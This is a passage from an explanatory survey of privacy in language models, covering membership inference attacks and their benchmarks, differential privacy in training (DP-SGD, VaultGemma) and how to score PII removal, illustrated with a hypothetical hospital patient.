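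The test would estimate memorization as the difference in recovery rates between training and unseen identifiers at the same level of overlap. If Luo and colleagues are right about models in general, Pythia should recover both groups equally often at every level. If Maricato is right, it should recover the training identifiers more often, including those with high overlap that the filter would have removed. If it did so only in code, or only for identifiers with dozens of copies, both studies would have generalised too far from their samples. About 900 identifiers per group would be enough to distinguish a recovery rate of 12 per cent from one of 8 per cent with reasonable reliability.

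Researchers could run a cleaner version of this test on the Hubble models, some of which were trained on planted biographies. They could give the same prompt to a model that had trained on a person's email address and to one that had not, so the comparison would not depend on two groups of people being alike. This version would not measure how often real addresses leak from the Pile, so it would supplement the Pythia test. Neither version would need much computing time, since Maricato's main experiments took less than 50 hours of GPU time.

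## Tests of whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It can sometimes reveal a secret even if the model reproduces none of its training text. Suppose the Karsund hospital trains a model only on letters about patients with epilepsy. Maria Lund's employer has a copy of a letter about her that mentions a fall at work and a night under observation but no diagnosis. If the employer can establish that this letter was in the training data, it learns that she has epilepsy.

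Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, describe an existing model that predicts from blood tests how well an immunotherapy for cancer will work. Finding that someone's record was in its training data reveals that the person has cancer. The same finding about a model trained on the general population may be harmless. People also use these tests to show that a developer trained on copyrighted books, or on the questions of an exam that the model later passed.

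### How the attack works

A model usually predicts a text slightly better if it trained on it. The attacker first measures the model's loss on the text, $L_M(x)$, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. A low loss may only mean that the text is ordinary, so the attacker also computes the loss of a second model, the reference, which trained on similar text but preferably not on this one. The score is the difference:

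$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_M(x).$$

Finally, the attacker picks a threshold and calls every text that scores above it a member, meaning that it was in the training data.

The losses in this example are invented. A routine letter about a change of tablets has a loss of 1.6 under the hospital's model and 1.7 under the reference, so it scores 0.1. Maria Lund's letter is more unusual, with losses of 2.4 and 3.0, so it scores 0.6. The routine letter looks more like training text by loss alone, but Maria Lund's letter has the higher score. With a threshold of 0.4, the attacker concludes that only her letter was in the training data.

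A good reference model is hard to find, because developers all collect much the same web pages. Most refinements either do without one or use a great many:

- The zlib attack divides the loss by the text's compressed size.
- The neighbourhood attack compares the loss with that of slightly altered copies of the text.
- Min-K% looks only at the least probable tokens, such as the bottom fifth. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how predictable each position in the text was.
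- The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without, and judges which group the target model resembles more.

### Counting hits and false alarms

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers usually plot one against the other for every threshold and report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

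An AUC near 0.5 can hide a serious leak. Suppose a tester scores 1,000 letters that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not. Ten of the members score higher than every non-member, while the scores of the other 990 are spread exactly like those of the non-members. The AUC is

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505,$$

which looks like guessing. But an attacker who sets the threshold just above the highest non-member identifies ten patients without a single mistake. For this reason, many researchers also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1 per cent.

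### WikiMIA, MIMIR and the blind baselines

Testing an attack requires texts known to be in or out of the training data, and these are hard to identify when developers keep that data secret. WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, uses dates to determine membership. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023, too late to be in the training data of the models tested. Early results looked good, with Min-K%++, the best published attack, reaching an AUC of 0.84 and identifying 43.2 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

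Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, got much worse results when the training documents and the unseen documents came from the same period. They built a benchmark called MIMIR from the Pile's official training and test sets and ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On the Pile as a whole, the best attack on the largest model reached an AUC of 0.558. GitHub code was the only source on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

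Duan and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that developers usually make about one pass over a huge corpus, so a single text has little effect on the model. In a separate test, AUC rose with the number of passes. The second is that texts outside the training data share many phrases with it. In unseen Wikipedia texts, 32.5 per cent of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training set. The figure for code was 76.9 per cent, yet code was the easiest source to attack, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

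Attacks that infer whether a text was in the training data may have succeeded on WikiMIA because its members and non-members differ in age. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested blind baselines, which are classifiers that guess membership from the text alone, without querying the model. The simplest one labelled a text a member if every date in it was earlier than 2023. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it identified 52.3 per cent of WikiMIA's members, more than the best attack. A classifier based on which words a text contained identified 94.7 per cent.

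Blind baselines beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined, although the builders of some datasets had tried to make members and non-members alike. One dataset consisted of scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain certain terms, such as "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month. The blind baseline narrowly beat the best attack on this dataset, identifying 2.7 per cent of members against 2.5 per cent, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

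The word-based classifier scored higher than the attacks without using the model, so a good score on WikiMIA is no evidence that an attack detects membership. The result doesn't prove that the attacks were detecting dates, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and most of the attacks don't.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme case to show why members (texts in the training data) and non-members should be random draws from the same collection. If someone added "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every training text and to no others, an attack could be almost perfect without using the model. When both groups are random draws from the same collection, nobody can do better than chance from the text alone, so any better result must come from the model.

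Even MIMIR falls short of this standard, because removing test documents that overlapped heavily with the training set left a slightly unusual group of non-members. Wang and colleagues cite a word-based classifier that reached an AUC of 0.86 on some versions of the benchmark. They avoid the problem by attacking a model partway through training. Because the training texts are shuffled, those already used and those still to come are alike. On this test, six attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing.

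*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the four benchmarks and includes Maricato's blind results for WikiMIA and MIMIR.

| Benchmark | Source of the non-members | AUC of a blind classifier | AUC of the best attack |
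|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Later Wikipedia pages | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| MIMIR | The Pile's test set, filtered | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Wang and colleagues | Texts the model has yet to train on | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Shi and colleagues | Matched unseen texts | 0.50 | 0.68 |

An attack clearly beats the blind classifier only in the last row. Among methods that needed no labelled examples, the simple zlib attack did best, ahead of all the more elaborate later ones. Much of the attacks' success came from collections of maths problems, where the eight most effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else.

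### Stronger attacks and their cost

The weak results might only mean that the attacks were poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a very large scale. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web texts, so members and non-members did not differ systematically. They used 128 reference models for each attack.

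When the models made one pass over the usual amount of text for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Adding reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling them from 128 to 256 in one test raised the AUC by only 0.2 per cent. More passes did help the attacker, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Even this attack was unreliable for single texts. For many texts in the training data, the chance of a correct decision was close to one half, and the decision could change if the model saw the same texts in a different order during training. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest in one test, 287 were not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the other 713. Extracting the easiest one with a 90 per cent chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A text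 can therefore affect a model enough for an attacker to detect it, even if nobody can realistically get the model to reproduce it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining after swapping in one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. Their reference model was the developer's own, which had trained on the same data apart from the swaps and was better than any reference a real attacker would have.

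The main comparison used 4,832 pairs, and each added document appeared in the training data only once. The added document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85.4 per cent of pairs, so a single appearance clearly has an effect. The attack's AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent it identified only 3.8 per cent of members. Adjusting the score for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8 per cent. The AUC fell to 0.603 with an earlier published version of the model as the reference, and was at most 0.566 without any reference.

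Repetition made detection much easier. The attack caught 6 per cent of scientific papers that appeared once, 41 per cent of those that appeared four times and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times. These percentages are rough, since there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher counts. After further training to make the model follow instructions, 89 per cent of the average effect of a single appearance remained.

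### People who are much more exposed than average

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient separately. They used seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart traces and health records, and trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients in each. For every record, they could compare models trained on it with models that weren't. The overall AUCs were close to those of random guessing, but for a few patients the attack was almost always right.

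The number of such patients grew with the size of the model. On a dataset of skin images, no patients had an individual AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but one in ten did with one of the larger models. The risk also differed between groups. In emergency department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1 per cent of records as in the whole dataset. For some patients, an attacker needed only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

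These were classifiers, which output a diagnosis or a similar label, so the percentages do not carry over to models that generate text. But language models also show signs of a small exposed group. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, when half of the candidates were members, a stricter procedure designed to limit false accusations picked out on average 54 of the 4,832 members and three non-members. Maricato makes a similar argument from the email addresses and phone numbers that Pythia reproduced. Neither result shows how many people are highly exposed in a large commercial model.

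### What a positive result proves about one document

Suppose an attack with a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags Maria Lund's letter. It is tempting to conclude that the letter was in the training data with 99 per cent certainty, but this is wrong. The answer also depends on how many of the letters under test are members. If that share is $\pi$, the proportion of flagged letters that really are members is

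$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Banaei and colleagues work this out for the attack that caught 3.8 per cent of members. If half of the candidates are members, 79 per cent of the flagged documents are too. If 5 per cent are members, this falls to 17 per cent, and if one candidate in 500 is a member, it falls to 0.8 per cent. An employer with good reason to suspect that Maria Lund is in the dataset can learn more from a positive result than someone who tests thousands of strangers.

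The accuracy of an estimated false positive rate depends on the non-members used to estimate it. In the same experiment, training the model on scientific papers also raised the probability it gave to other scientific papers that were not in its training data. This increase was almost twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. Similarly, a letter about an epilepsy patient whom the hospital left out of the training data may score high because it resembles the letters that were included, so comparing it with letters from a heart clinic would mislead the employer.

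Testing more documents does not correct this error. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 unseen scientific papers with unseen posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. Combining evidence from several documents works well when the documents are properly matched. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data. With the earlier published version as the reference, the same chance required 87 pairs.

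Banaei and colleagues conclude that the error rate is too high to support claims about most single documents, but that claims about a whole collection can be sound. They make an exception for short, formulaic texts. The attack caught 52 per cent of Stack Exchange posts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, provided the threshold came from other Stack Exchange posts. Maricato prefers extraction, which can be more convincing for a single document if guessing is ruled out. But extraction would have missed all 713 members that Hayes and colleagues identified.

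Researchers also disagree about what counts as a member. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training texts, the attacks classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than real non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase may keep the sensitive information even though it no longer matches the original. If the hospital had trained on a reworded version of Maria Lund's letter, "not a member" would be the correct answer for the employer's copy, but the dataset would still have contained information about her.

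### Contamination and privacy audits

Contamination means that a model's training data included the documents it is tested on, or their content. Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, treat detecting contamination as the same basic problem as membership inference, applied to a dataset instead of a single text. Contamination is easier to detect than the membership of a single text in one respect, because the evidence from a benchmark's many documents can be combined.

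Shi and colleagues tested attacks on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Five of the best attacks distinguished problems in the training data of the largest OLMo 2 model from unseen problems in the same collection with an average AUC of 0.97. Each training problem appeared six times, which may have helped, although web pages with nine copies were much harder to detect. The high score also depended on having comparable unseen problems. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching training texts to comparable unseen texts in other kinds of text, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, with some rising and others falling.

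Tong and colleagues add that paraphrased test material is still hard to detect. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on a benchmark, which matters for tests of PII removal that use a language model as the attacker.

A privacy audit is easier to do properly because the developer controls the training data. The Karsund hospital could set aside a random tenth of its letters before training and use them as the non-members. It should then report how many patients an attacker could identify at a very low false positive rate, and train several models on different random subsets to find out which patients are most exposed. An average attack success rate close to guessing is not enough to show that patients are safe. For example, Luo and colleagues found that eight attacks on passages containing email addresses did little better than guessing across 25 languages,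 but that result does not rule out a few highly exposed people or a better attack. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits the success of every possible membership attack, including those not yet invented.

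## Mathematical guarantees and whether they hold in practice

Differential privacy (DP) adds controlled randomness to training, so the same data could produce many different models. Suppose the Karsund hospital trains a model on its 1,000 discharge letters, then imagine a second run without Maria Lund's letter. Training is differentially private if every result is almost as likely without her letter as with it. Anyone who studies the finished model can then learn very little about whether her letter was in the data, or about anything in her letter that the other 999 don't reveal.

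Let $M$ be the training procedure, let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such choice,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, a result can be at most 1.11 times as likely with the letter as without it. At ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and at ε = 8 it is 2,981. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit. It must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a hospital that published each letter with probability δ would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0. With 1,000 letters and a δ of 0.001, it would publish one letter on average.

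Differential privacy limits only how much any one record can affect the model. If the model learns from the other letters that pilots who collapse at work have usually had a seizure, it will suggest that Maria Lund had one even if the hospital leaves her letter out of the training data.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which is the change to the parameters that would most improve the model's predictions on that batch. DP-SGD changes this step as follows:

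1. The program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, which is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise $z$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every parameter's total. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the batch size $B$ and updates the parameters.

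The update is therefore

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right).$$

Suppose the limit on gradient length is 1. A routine letter with a gradient of length 0.8 keeps its full influence, while Maria Lund's more unusual letter, with a gradient of length 5, loses four fifths of its, and the noise then hides most of what remains.

Every update still reveals a little, so an accounting program adds up the privacy loss over all of training and reports the total as ε and δ. The total depends on how the training software picks batches. Most accounting assumes Poisson subsampling, in which each record has a fixed, independent chance of entering each batch. Most training software instead shuffles the records and takes batches in order, because this is faster. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*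 (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) reports that most practical implementations shuffle but calculate ε as if they had used Poisson subsampling. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so a published ε can be too low even if the arithmetic is correct.

Ertan and van Dijk also prove a lower limit on the noise a developer must add. For one shuffled pass over the data in $M$ updates, the strongest possible attacker gains a substantial advantage if the noise multiplier is below $1/\sqrt{2 \ln M}$, which is 0.21 for 100,000 updates. Below that threshold, this attacker can reduce the rates of false alarms and missed members to about 27 per cent each, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips.

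Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy, and accuracy fell substantially in their experiments at the threshold. But the noise's effect on accuracy also depends on batch size, because DP-SGD adds noise once per batch and then divides the result by the number of examples in the batch. A developer who can use very large batches can therefore add more noise than the threshold requires and lose less accuracy. The theorem also assumes an attacker who observes every noisy update, and so knows much more than someone who has only the finished model. They attribute the limit more to this assumption than to the algorithm.

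### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of models that would make the attacker answer "member". The probability of this answer is the true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) if it was not. Substituting these into the inequality gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

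At ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the highest possible true positive rate is e² × 1 per cent, or about 7.4 per cent, if δ is small enough to ignore. At ε = 8 the same calculation gives 2,981 per cent, which is no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. At that ε, the bound limits the true positive rate only when the false positive rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

The guarantee also limits how certain an attacker can become. If Maria Lund's employer starts out believing there is a 50% chance that her letter was in the data, the model can raise that probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This is also the highest AUC an attack can reach on average over repeated training runs.

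| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest certainty from even odds | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 0.881 |
| 8 | No limit | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

Training at ε = 8 can still protect people in practice, as it did against the attacks by Lukas and colleagues. But such results apply only to the attacks tested, and the mathematical guarantee at this ε does not rule out a better attack that does much more damage.

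### What counts as one record

The value of ε means little unless the developer states what counts as one record. Suppose each letter is one record, ε is 2, and ten letters mention Maria Lund's seizure. Removing the first letter can change the probability of a result by a factor of $e^2$, removing the second can change it by $e^2$ again, and so on. Removing all ten can change it by

$$\left(e^{2}\right)^{10} = e^{20} \approx 485 \text{ million}.$$

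The guarantee protecting the fact that she had a seizure is therefore only ε = 20, which is too weak to be useful. The allowance δ also grows.

This matters for VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy in 2025. Its guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 500 to 800 English words. *VaultGemma* explains that the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and that each copy counts as a separate record. For a short web page included seven times, the guarantee therefore weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14, before counting any other page that repeats its contents. According to Google's announcement, the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but it can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

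A model should learn some information that is repeated in its training data, such as the capital of France, which appears thousands of times. But a rumour about a private person can also be copied widely, so the number of appearances does not distinguish public facts from private information.

Developers can answer this objection by protecting a larger unit. If the hospital treats all of a patient's letters as one record and clips their combined gradient, ten letters about Maria Lund no longer weaken the guarantee. Google recommends protecting whole users wherever a developer can tell whose data is whose, which the hospital can do but the builder of a web corpus usually can't. A larger unit also leaves fewer records to hide each person among, so the same ε reduces accuracy more. And it still doesn't protect details about a person that appear in someone else's text, as happened to the Enron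 employee's wife.

### VaultGemma and the cost of private pretraining

Most private training covers only fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected. A hospital might privately fine-tune a public model that had already memorized a patient's address from the web. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested this on the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia. With most methods of private fine-tuning, the model could often still reproduce more than 460 memorized passages from its pretraining data. Prefix tuning reduced the number to about 430.

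Google responded by training VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google used the same data mixture as for its Gemma 2 models, which contains 13 trillion tokens. To reduce the effect of the noise, it used an average of about 518,000 sequences per update, or roughly four passes over the data in 100,000 updates. The noise multiplier was 0.61, about three times Ertan and van Dijk's threshold. Google also used a form of Poisson subsampling with fixed-size batches, so the reported ε avoids the usual mismatch between training on shuffled data and a privacy analysis that assumes Poisson subsampling.

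Google detected no memorization in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy. This is stronger evidence that differential privacy helped because the model used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe, which led to more memorization than Gemma 3's when used without differential privacy.

The protection cost a great deal of capability, as these scores from the VaultGemma report show.

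| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its largest relative loss compared with Gemma 3 was on general knowledge, which makes sense because clipping and noise mainly suppress facts that appear in few places.

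A privately trained model can make false claims about facts it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used software to check the claims against the originals. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of the claims made by VaultGemma, which was trained privately, were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although OpenAI had released it before any of these articles existed. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2 per cent, Gemma 3 scored 51.9 and GPT-2 scored 27.7.

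Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect than ordinary fine-tuning on the accuracy of GPT-J's claims about AI topics. Researchers also use private fine-tuning to generate synthetic text as a substitute for confidential records. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent of the model's claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning on articles about those topics raised this to 37.7 per cent, and private fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it to 33.8 per cent. At ε = 8 the figure was 31.6 per cent, so the model had apparently learned nothing from the articles. The software that checked the claims often disagreed with human judges, but the judges also found more unsupported claims in the articles that the privately tuned model wrote.

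In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even with 60. These thresholds probably do not apply to a model such as VaultGemma, which was trained on far more data in far larger batches and did learn some trivia at ε = 2. Still, the experiment shows that teaching a model new facts privately from a small dataset can be hard. If the hospital asked such a model about Maria Lund, the model might give a false diagnosis even if it did not reveal her real one.

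VaultGemma was still the privately pretrained model that Ramesh and colleagues tested in September 2026. The following month, Google Research announced a new system for federated learning, which trains models on data from many users' devices, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. The system moves more of the computation to Google's servers and provides privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. Outside verification is useful because users normally have to trust a developer's statement of ε. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes an open-source library for private training that covers clipping, noise, batch selection, accounting and auditing. Google used parts of the library for VaultGemma.

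### Attacks on privately fine-tuned models

Researchers also attack privately trained models to measure how much they leak in practice. *PrivLM-Bench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, fine-tuned models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on three language-understanding tasks with ε = 8, then ran three kinds of attack on them. The attacks were meant to extract canaries, determine whether particular examples were in the training data, and reconstruct a user's input from the model's internal representation of it.

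The loss of accuracy varied widely. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can judge how two sentences are logically related, the larger version of RoBERTa fell from 90.1 to 83.5 per cent. The smaller version of BERT fell from 83.0 to 65.2, and the largest GPT-2 from 82.9 to 47.7. Guessing gets about a third right. The attacks were far weaker than those differential privacy assumes, in which the attacker could manipulate the whole dataset. This could mean that ε overstates the practical risk or that the attacks of 2023 were poor. Li and colleagues also point out that private fine-tuning does not protect text that people enter later. The noise is added during training, so it does not protect the symptoms a patient types into a hospital's model.

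Marek and colleagues used a stronger membership attack. They privately fine-tuned Pythia on six datasets, four from the same sources as its pretraining data and two from other sources (a set of chat dialogues and German Wikipedia). The strong attack compares the fine-tuned model with a shadow model, which the attacker trains in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. A simpler attack compares the fine-tuned model with the original Pythia. The table shows the average AUCs.

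| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a shadow model | Like the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| | Unlike it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| With the original Pythia | Like the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| | Unlike it | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data resembling the pretraining data leaks more at the same ε, even if none of it was in the pretraining data. They recommend very strict settings, such as an ε below 0.1.

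However, some of these results are higher than the guarantee allows. At ε = 0.1 the highest possible average AUC is 0.525, and a more generous way of counting raises this only to about 0.55. The shadow-model attack averaged 0.61 and 0.64, and it averaged 0.75 when fine-tuning changed all of the model's parameters and the data resembled the pretraining data. A single run can exceed the limit by luck, but an average of 0.75 across four datasets is unlikely to be luck. Choosing the best result from several attack settings would also inflate the score.

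Either the training did not provide the reported protection, or the attack was detecting something other than membership. The second explanation would account for how little the AUC changed with ε. On data resembling the pretraining data, tightening ε from 8 to 0.1 lowered the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.75 when fine-tuning changed every parameter. When fine-tuning changed only the last layer, the AUC went from 0.70 to 0.71. A real leak from individual records should shrink much more when ε is 80 times smaller. Researchers could check by running the same attack on a model fine-tuned on neither group of texts. If the AUC were still well above 0.5, the attack would be detecting something other than membership.

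The difference between 0.78 and 0.73 is therefore weak evidence that similarity to the pretraining data increases leakage. The simpler attack shows a difference in the same direction at ε = 8 and stays within the theoretical limit, but that difference is also small. There is stronger evidence that the attacker's resources matter a lot, because without a shadow model the attacker did little better than guessing at ε = 8.

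### Rewriting a text under differential privacy

The hospital could instead apply differential privacy to the letters themselves, by having a program rewrite each one at random before anyone outside reads it. Under local differential privacy, the program $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x) = z] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(y) = z]$$

for any two input texts $x$ and $y$ and any output $z$. This is much more demanding than private training. A letter about a seizure and a letter about a broken ankle must be almost equally likely to produce the same output, so at a small ε the output can say hardly anything about either patient.

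Some programs replace one word at a time, but the privacy losses add up, so a 200-word letter with ε = 1 for each word has a total ε of 200. The resulting text is also often ungrammatical. Other programs add noise to a numerical representation of the whole document, but they produce readable text only when ε is high.

In *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025) tried a compromise called DP-ST. DP-ST reduces a text to short statements, each made of a subject, a verb and an object. It replaces each statement with one chosen at random, favouring similar ones, from a collection of 13.4 million taken from public web pages. A language model then joins the replacements into a readable text. This step does not weaken the guarantee, because the language model never receives the original.

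In the standard version of this random choice, a candidate with similarity $s$ to the original is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon s/2}$. Suppose a 200-word text contains six statements. The strictest setting that Meisenbacher and colleagues tested would give the text a total ε of 20, or 3.3 per statement. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 would be 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.3. The loosest setting would give a total ε of 200 and make the closer candidate about 22,000 times as likely, so the program would nearly always pick something close to the original.

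Even the strict setting gives weaker privacy than one would expect from its ε. DP-ST picks replacements only from a cluster of related statements, typically 67 to 268, and its guarantee holds only within that cluster, so a reader may learn roughly what each original statement was about. If the program finds no statements in a text, it returns the text unchanged.

Because the formal guarantees are hard to compare, researchers also measure privacy by how much the rewriting reduces an adversary's performance. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a text's author or the author's gender, and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. A static adversary trains on original texts, while an adaptive adversary trains on rewritten ones. The adaptive test is more informative, since a classifier trained on originals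 may fail only because the rewritten texts differ from its training data.

They then weigh the adversary's loss against the loss of usefulness. If $U_o$ and $U_p$ are the usefulness scores of the original and rewritten texts, and $A_o$ and $A_p$ are the adversary's scores on them, the relative gain is

$$\text{RG} = \frac{U_p}{U_o} - \frac{A_p}{A_o}.$$

For example, if usefulness falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the adversary's score falls from 0.90 to 0.54, the relative gain is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. DP-ST was the only method tested that had a positive average relative gain.

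A positive relative gain is weaker evidence than it seems. For three of the five datasets, usefulness was measured only by another language model's ratings of qualities such as fluency and clarity, so a fluent text can score well even if its claims differ from the original's. One customer had praised a photo-book company's price, delivery and quality, but the rewritten review begins "It was a great experience for young person" and mentions none of the three. Meisenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that DP-ST discards detail, and suggest that better software for extracting statements would help. That might be enough for product reviews, but a medical researcher needs to know that the patient had a seizure and not something similar. The adversary's score is also a narrow measure of privacy, because a text can disguise its author's style and still identify someone, for example by describing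 the only harbour pilot in Karsund.

### Who may know what

Differential privacy doesn't account for contextual integrity, the idea that privacy depends on who shares information with whom and on what terms. A privately trained model has the same ε whether the hospital lets only its own doctors use it or puts it on a public website, though Maria Lund would probably object much more to the website.

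Selective differential privacy comes closer to how people think about sensitive information. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) describes a rule that marks the private parts of each text, so that the training program adds noise only for those parts. This preserves more of the model's accuracy. But someone has to write the rule, and marking private content in a very large dataset is prohibitively expensive. Indirect clues, such as Bob's question about custody, also stay unprotected if the rule misses them. Even with a perfect rule, the hospital would still have to decide who may use the model and for what.

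## Scoring texts from which identifiers have been removed

Removing PII does not mathematically guarantee privacy, so researchers have to measure how well it protects people. The same tool can score above 99 per cent on one measure and 33 per cent on another.

### How tools find and remove details

The table shows the common methods applied to a sentence from one of the Karsund hospital's letters: "Maria Lund, 47, harbour pilot in Karsund, came in on 3 March after a seizure."

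| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Redaction | ███, ███, harbour pilot in ███, came in on ███ after a seizure. |
| Masking | `***** ****, **, harbour pilot in *******, came in on * ***** after a seizure.` |
| Tags | PERSON, AGE, harbour pilot in LOCATION, came in on DATE after a seizure. |
| Pseudonyms | Anna Berg, 51, harbour pilot in Nordvik, came in on 9 June after a seizure. |
| Generalisation | A woman in her forties who works at sea came in early in the year after a seizure. |

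Masking reveals a little information if it keeps the length of each word. A date masked as "* *****", for example, must fall in the first nine days of March or April, the only months with five letters. Pseudonyms keep the text natural, and they make a real name that the software missed hard to spot. But the software has to use the same pseudonym for a person every time, even when a letter switches from "Maria Lund" to "Mrs Lund". According to *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), Anoppi, a tool for Finnish legal texts, assigns identifiers to keep its replacements consistent.

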